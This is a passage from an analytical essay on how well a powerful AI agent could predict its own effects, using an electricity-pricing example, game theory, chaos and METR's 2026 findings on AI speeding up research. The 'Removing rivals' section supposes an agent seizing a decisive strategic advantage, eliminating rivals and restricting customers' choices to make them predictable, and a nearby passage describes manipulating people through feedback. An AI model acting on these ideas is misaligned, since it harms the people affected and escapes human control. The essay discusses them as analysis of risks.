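| 1 cent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 cents | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 cents | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 40 cents | 1.0 | 16.1 | 2.1 |

In the k = 0.01 column, doubling the price rise from 20 to 40 cents roughly quadruples the error, because a larger action changes m more and the agent then multiplies its error about m by a larger x. For large actions, the error is close to kx².

The last column could describe an agent that understands its customers well enough to foresee most of the changes in m, so that the part it fails to foresee is only a tenth as large. With this tenfold improvement in foresight, the agent's actions can become only about three times larger before its errors return to their old size. Its foresight has to grow with the square of its actions to keep its errors the same, whereas in the basic model it only had to grow in proportion to them.

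The result assumes that customers never stop changing in surprising ways. But customers might run out of ways to adapt, or the agent might raise prices so regularly that they develop habits. In either case, m would settle down and the agent's errors would shrink again. The mathematics does not determine which of these would happen.

### Actions nobody has tried

A powerful agent can do things nobody has done before, so it has no records of the results. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) considers how a machine could improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Benthall argues that rewriting its own code has limited benefit, because accuracy has a maximum, hardware limits speed, and the machine can improve its starting assumptions only by learning. To get better data, it has to interact with the world.

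Benthall goes too far in concluding that fears of a machine rapidly making itself far more intelligent are misplaced. A machine might be a long way from the limits set by its hardware and data, and a powerful one could buy more hardware and collect more data. But it couldn't learn by thinking alone how customers would respond to a price that nobody has ever charged.

Small trials may not show it either. Suppose that demand actually falls by

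y = m·x + 0.05x² + u

because some customers start using their own generators once prices get high enough. At 1 cent, the extra term is only 0.05 gigawatts, and even an agent that knew m exactly would need about 1,600 trials to detect it reliably. At 10 cents it is 5 gigawatts. An agent that had experimented carefully at 1 cent, and had excellent forecasts there, would miss by about 5 gigawatts on its first large rise.

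Still, people often predict the results of untried actions well when they understand the laws involved. Engineers landed the first astronauts on the Moon using physics they had tested elsewhere. This worked because the Moon doesn't react to engineers' plans. The results of a new action are much harder to predict when they depend on how people respond and nobody knows which features of their behaviour would stay the same.

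An agent in this position may not even know how uncertain it should be. For such situations, Barlevy reviews the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. If the agent knows only that m is between 0.5 and 1.5, an agent following this rule raises the price by the full 10 cents, more than Brainard's 8, because then it can't miss by more than 5 gigawatts, apart from the weather. But if m could be negative, any rise could make the 10-gigawatt shortage larger, so it leaves the price alone. Barlevy likewise concludes that planning for the worst can make a policymaker either bolder or more cautious, depending on the model.

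### Rivals who predict back

Customers react to the agent's prices but mostly don't try to outguess it, as a rival does. In the story Morgenstern used, Holmes takes a train towards Dover and can get off early at Canterbury, and Moriarty has to guess which station he will choose. If Holmes chose Dover 60 percent of the time and Moriarty worked this out, Moriarty would always go to Dover and catch him 60 percent of the time. If Holmes tossed a coin, Moriarty would be right half the time, however clever he was.

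The same problem arises when machines predict each other. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other. They would face a version of the liar paradox, because each would change any move that the other had predicted. If each simulated the other's reasoning to predict its move, the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and neither player would finish. The paradox disappears if both players choose each move with a probability of one third.

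In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved more generally that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another just by watching what the others do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) suggests that people might be even harder to predict because they aren't perfectly rational. This doesn't follow, since irrational people often have habits that are easy to exploit.

Rivals can learn to predict each other's probabilities under some conditions. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to an equilibrium if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Researchers call this a "grain of truth".

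It is hard to guarantee that the strategies a player considers for its rival include the one the rival actually uses. If the player considers only simple strategies, its own best reply may be more complicated than any of them. A rival that reasons in the same way will then also use a strategy the player hasn't considered. If the player adds these more complicated strategies, the best reply to the larger set may be more complicated again.

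*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves this problem with an idealised device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle themselves, and it answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to a wide range of games. "Limit-computable" means that a program can get closer and closer to the right answer, possibly without ever being able to confirm that it has reached it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related result, in which the predictions of an agent that starts with a grain of truth converge to the true probabilities even while the other agents are still learning.

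These results show that rivals can do only limited damage to an agent's ability to predict. Moriarty can't tell which station Holmes will choose, but he can learn that the odds are even. Foster and Young's result applies to players who only watch each other's actions. An AI agent that could read its rival's code might know more, though it still couldn't predict a choice that the rival made by tossing a coin.

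An agent's influence matters here mainly because it gives others more to gain from predicting the agent. A household's electricity use isn't worth predicting, but the owner of a large battery could make a lot of money by guessing the grid agent's next price rise and filling the battery first. The agent could make its price rises less predictable, but this would also confuse its ordinary customers.

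### Predicting one's own choices

The more influence an agent has, the more the future it is predicting depends on its own later choices. An agent that sets electricity prices for a grid can't forecast next winter's demand without knowing what it will charge then. An astronomer forecasting an eclipse doesn't have this problem, because her choices don't affect the eclipse.

There are old arguments that no agent can completely predict a world it is part of. Karl Popper pointed out that we can't predict today what we will only discover tomorrow, because then we would already have discovered it. If next winter's prices depend on something the agent has yet to learn, it can't be sure of them now. The brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that a correct prediction of someone's choice, based on the state of her brain, might become wrong if she believed it, because believing it would change her brain.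 The physicist David Wolpert proved that no machine, however fast, can correctly predict everything about a universe that contains it.

The simplest case is a machine that reads a forecast of its own next move and then does the opposite, so no forecast it reads can be right. This is like the election in which every published forecast was wrong, except that here the same machine makes the forecast and reacts to it.

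However, most agents don't try to defy their own forecasts. If you plan to cook dinner tonight and expect to carry out the plan, the expectation is a fixed point. The grid agent could adopt a rule, such as raising the price by 8 cents whenever it is 10 gigawatts short, and then predict its own prices as well as it predicts shortages. The arguments of Popper, MacKay and Wolpert show that some self-predictions must fail, but they don't rule out this kind.

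An agent that follows a fixed rule has to ignore some of what it learns later. If it discovers in December that its customers have bought batteries, it can either keep to the rule and respond badly, or change the rule and make its old forecasts wrong. An agent that expects to learn quickly should therefore expect to be bad at predicting its own actions. That can be acceptable, because it may also expect its later choices to be better than any it could commit to now.

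### Correcting instead of predicting

A powerful agent may not need to predict its effects precisely if it can keep correcting them. Suppose the agent believes the multiplier is 1, but it is actually 0.6. The agent raises the price by 10 cents to close a 10-gigawatt shortage, and 4 gigawatts remain. It then adds 4 cents, which leaves 1.6 gigawatts, and another 1.6 cents, which leaves 0.64. If the true multiplier is 1.4, the same method overshoots by 4 gigawatts, then undershoots by 1.6, then overshoots by 0.64. Each correction multiplies the gap by 1 − m, where m is the true multiplier, so the gap shrinks whenever m is between 0 and 2.

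With a few rounds of feedback, an agent that knows m only roughly can get about as close to its target as the weather allows. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* also finds that gradual adjustment is best when a policymaker can act repeatedly. Such an agent leaves less for anyone to forecast, like a central bank that offsets every disturbance it can foresee. This is probably the most important reason to think that power makes the world easier to predict, and it applies to many disturbances besides shortages.

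Until the corrections have had time to work, though, the agent's action makes demand harder to predict. The agent can forecast the shortage to within about 1 gigawatt if it does nothing. Raising the price by 10 cents should eliminate the shortage on average, but the forecast could easily be off by 5 gigawatts. Correcting mistakes through feedback also works only if they do no permanent harm. The agent can try again after an hour-long blackout, but it may not be able to if its action drives the region's factories abroad.

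Chaotic systems seem to be the hardest case for any predictor, because tiny errors grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could foresee. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. If an error doubles every day, a forecaster who starts with an error of one millionth will be off by about 1 after 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten days.

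But the same sensitivity means that small pushes can have large effects. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system to a regular path that it would otherwise leave. Suppose the agent measures the system each day to within 0.001 and removes the deviation it finds. The next day, the system will be off by at most 0.002, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. Its actions are so small that multiplier uncertainty hardly matters.

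One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay therefore suggested that chaotic systems might as well be called steerable systems. Another replied that this works only while the agent keeps intervening. In the example, if the agent loses contact for ten days, the deviation grows to about 1 and the system could be anywhere. Other agents with their own feedback can also cancel the pushes, or base their decisions on random numbers that the first agent can't influence.

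Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, and that this might make it harder for a very intelligent machine to manipulate people. This is only mildly reassuring, because con artists manipulate people without predicting their exact thoughts. They watch how each victim reacts and adjust the story.

### Removing rivals

Moriarty could have avoided the guessing match by posting men at both stations. An agent with enough influence can often replace a prediction it can't make with an action that works in every case. It might also remove its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Benthall criticises, calls a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Nobody could outguess an agent with such a lead, so it would face one less major source of unpredictability.

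However, an agent would find it hard to predict what would happen as it tried to become dominant. Removing a strong rival is a large action that the agent has probably never tried, and the rival has strong reasons to foresee and resist it. The agent might therefore find its surroundings least predictable just before it became dominant.

Even a dominant agent would still face people who respond to its actions. A grid agent that bought all the large batteries would no longer have to anticipate what their owners would do, but its customers could still insulate their homes or move away. The agent could make its customers more predictable by limiting their choices, for instance by rationing electricity so that each household always used the same amount. This would make its forecasts nearly perfect but leave its customers worse off.

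### Knowing the end without the path

An agent may be able to predict where it will end up without predicting how it will get there. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the example of the chess program Stockfish. You can be almost sure that Stockfish will beat you, but you can't predict its moves, because if you could, you could play as well as it does. The page argues that as an AI became more intelligent, people would find its individual actions harder to predict but could be more confident that it would reach its goal.

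Even Stockfish can't predict at the start of a game what its thirtieth move will be, because that depends on its opponent. But it could correctly predict that it would beat an amateur. This answers part of the worry about self-prediction, since an agent that can't predict its own choices may still be able to predict their result.

The chess example makes prediction look easier than it usually is. Everybody knows Stockfish's goal, the rules never change, and the opponent is much weaker. If the opponent were equally strong, nobody could be sure who would win. Outsiders might not know a powerful AI agent's goal, in which case knowing that it would succeed would tell them little.

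Unlike a move in chess, a change in the price of electricity has side effects. The grid agent that keeps correcting its price can be confident that the shortage will end, but it has to raise the price by 10/m cents above normal, which is about 7 cents if m is 1.4 and about 17 cents if m is 0.6. The agent can predict demand, but not its customers' bills, how many of them will fall into debt, or what they will think of whoever put it in charge. Feedback moves the agent's uncertainty about its own influence from the outcome it controls to everything else its actions affect. An agent with great power over one outcome could therefore be able to predict that outcome much better than the rest of its world.

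### A trend that AI has already broken

AI is already changing the pace of its own progress, which people try to forecast. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

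The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that could help its competitors.

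To double overall AI progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up in work is now around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

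Many outside forecasters had expected far less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anyone who extended the older trend would have expected about half the progress that METR found. That trend came from years when AI did little of the research, so it was a poor guide once AI did much more, just as the old Phillips curve was a poor guide once people expected inflation.

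This is good evidence that AI's influence can upset the forecasts of people watching from outside. It isn't evidence about whether an AI agent can foresee its own effects, because METR didn't test any AI system's forecasts of how much it would speed up research. Many researchers and many copies of several models did the work, so it also isn't a case of a single agent acting on its world. Some of the outsiders' surprise was due to secrecy, since Anthropic had unreleased models and internal data that they couldn't see. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report.

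METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Forecasters can fit a steeper trend to the past year, but that trend too will go out of date if AI's share of the research keeps growing.
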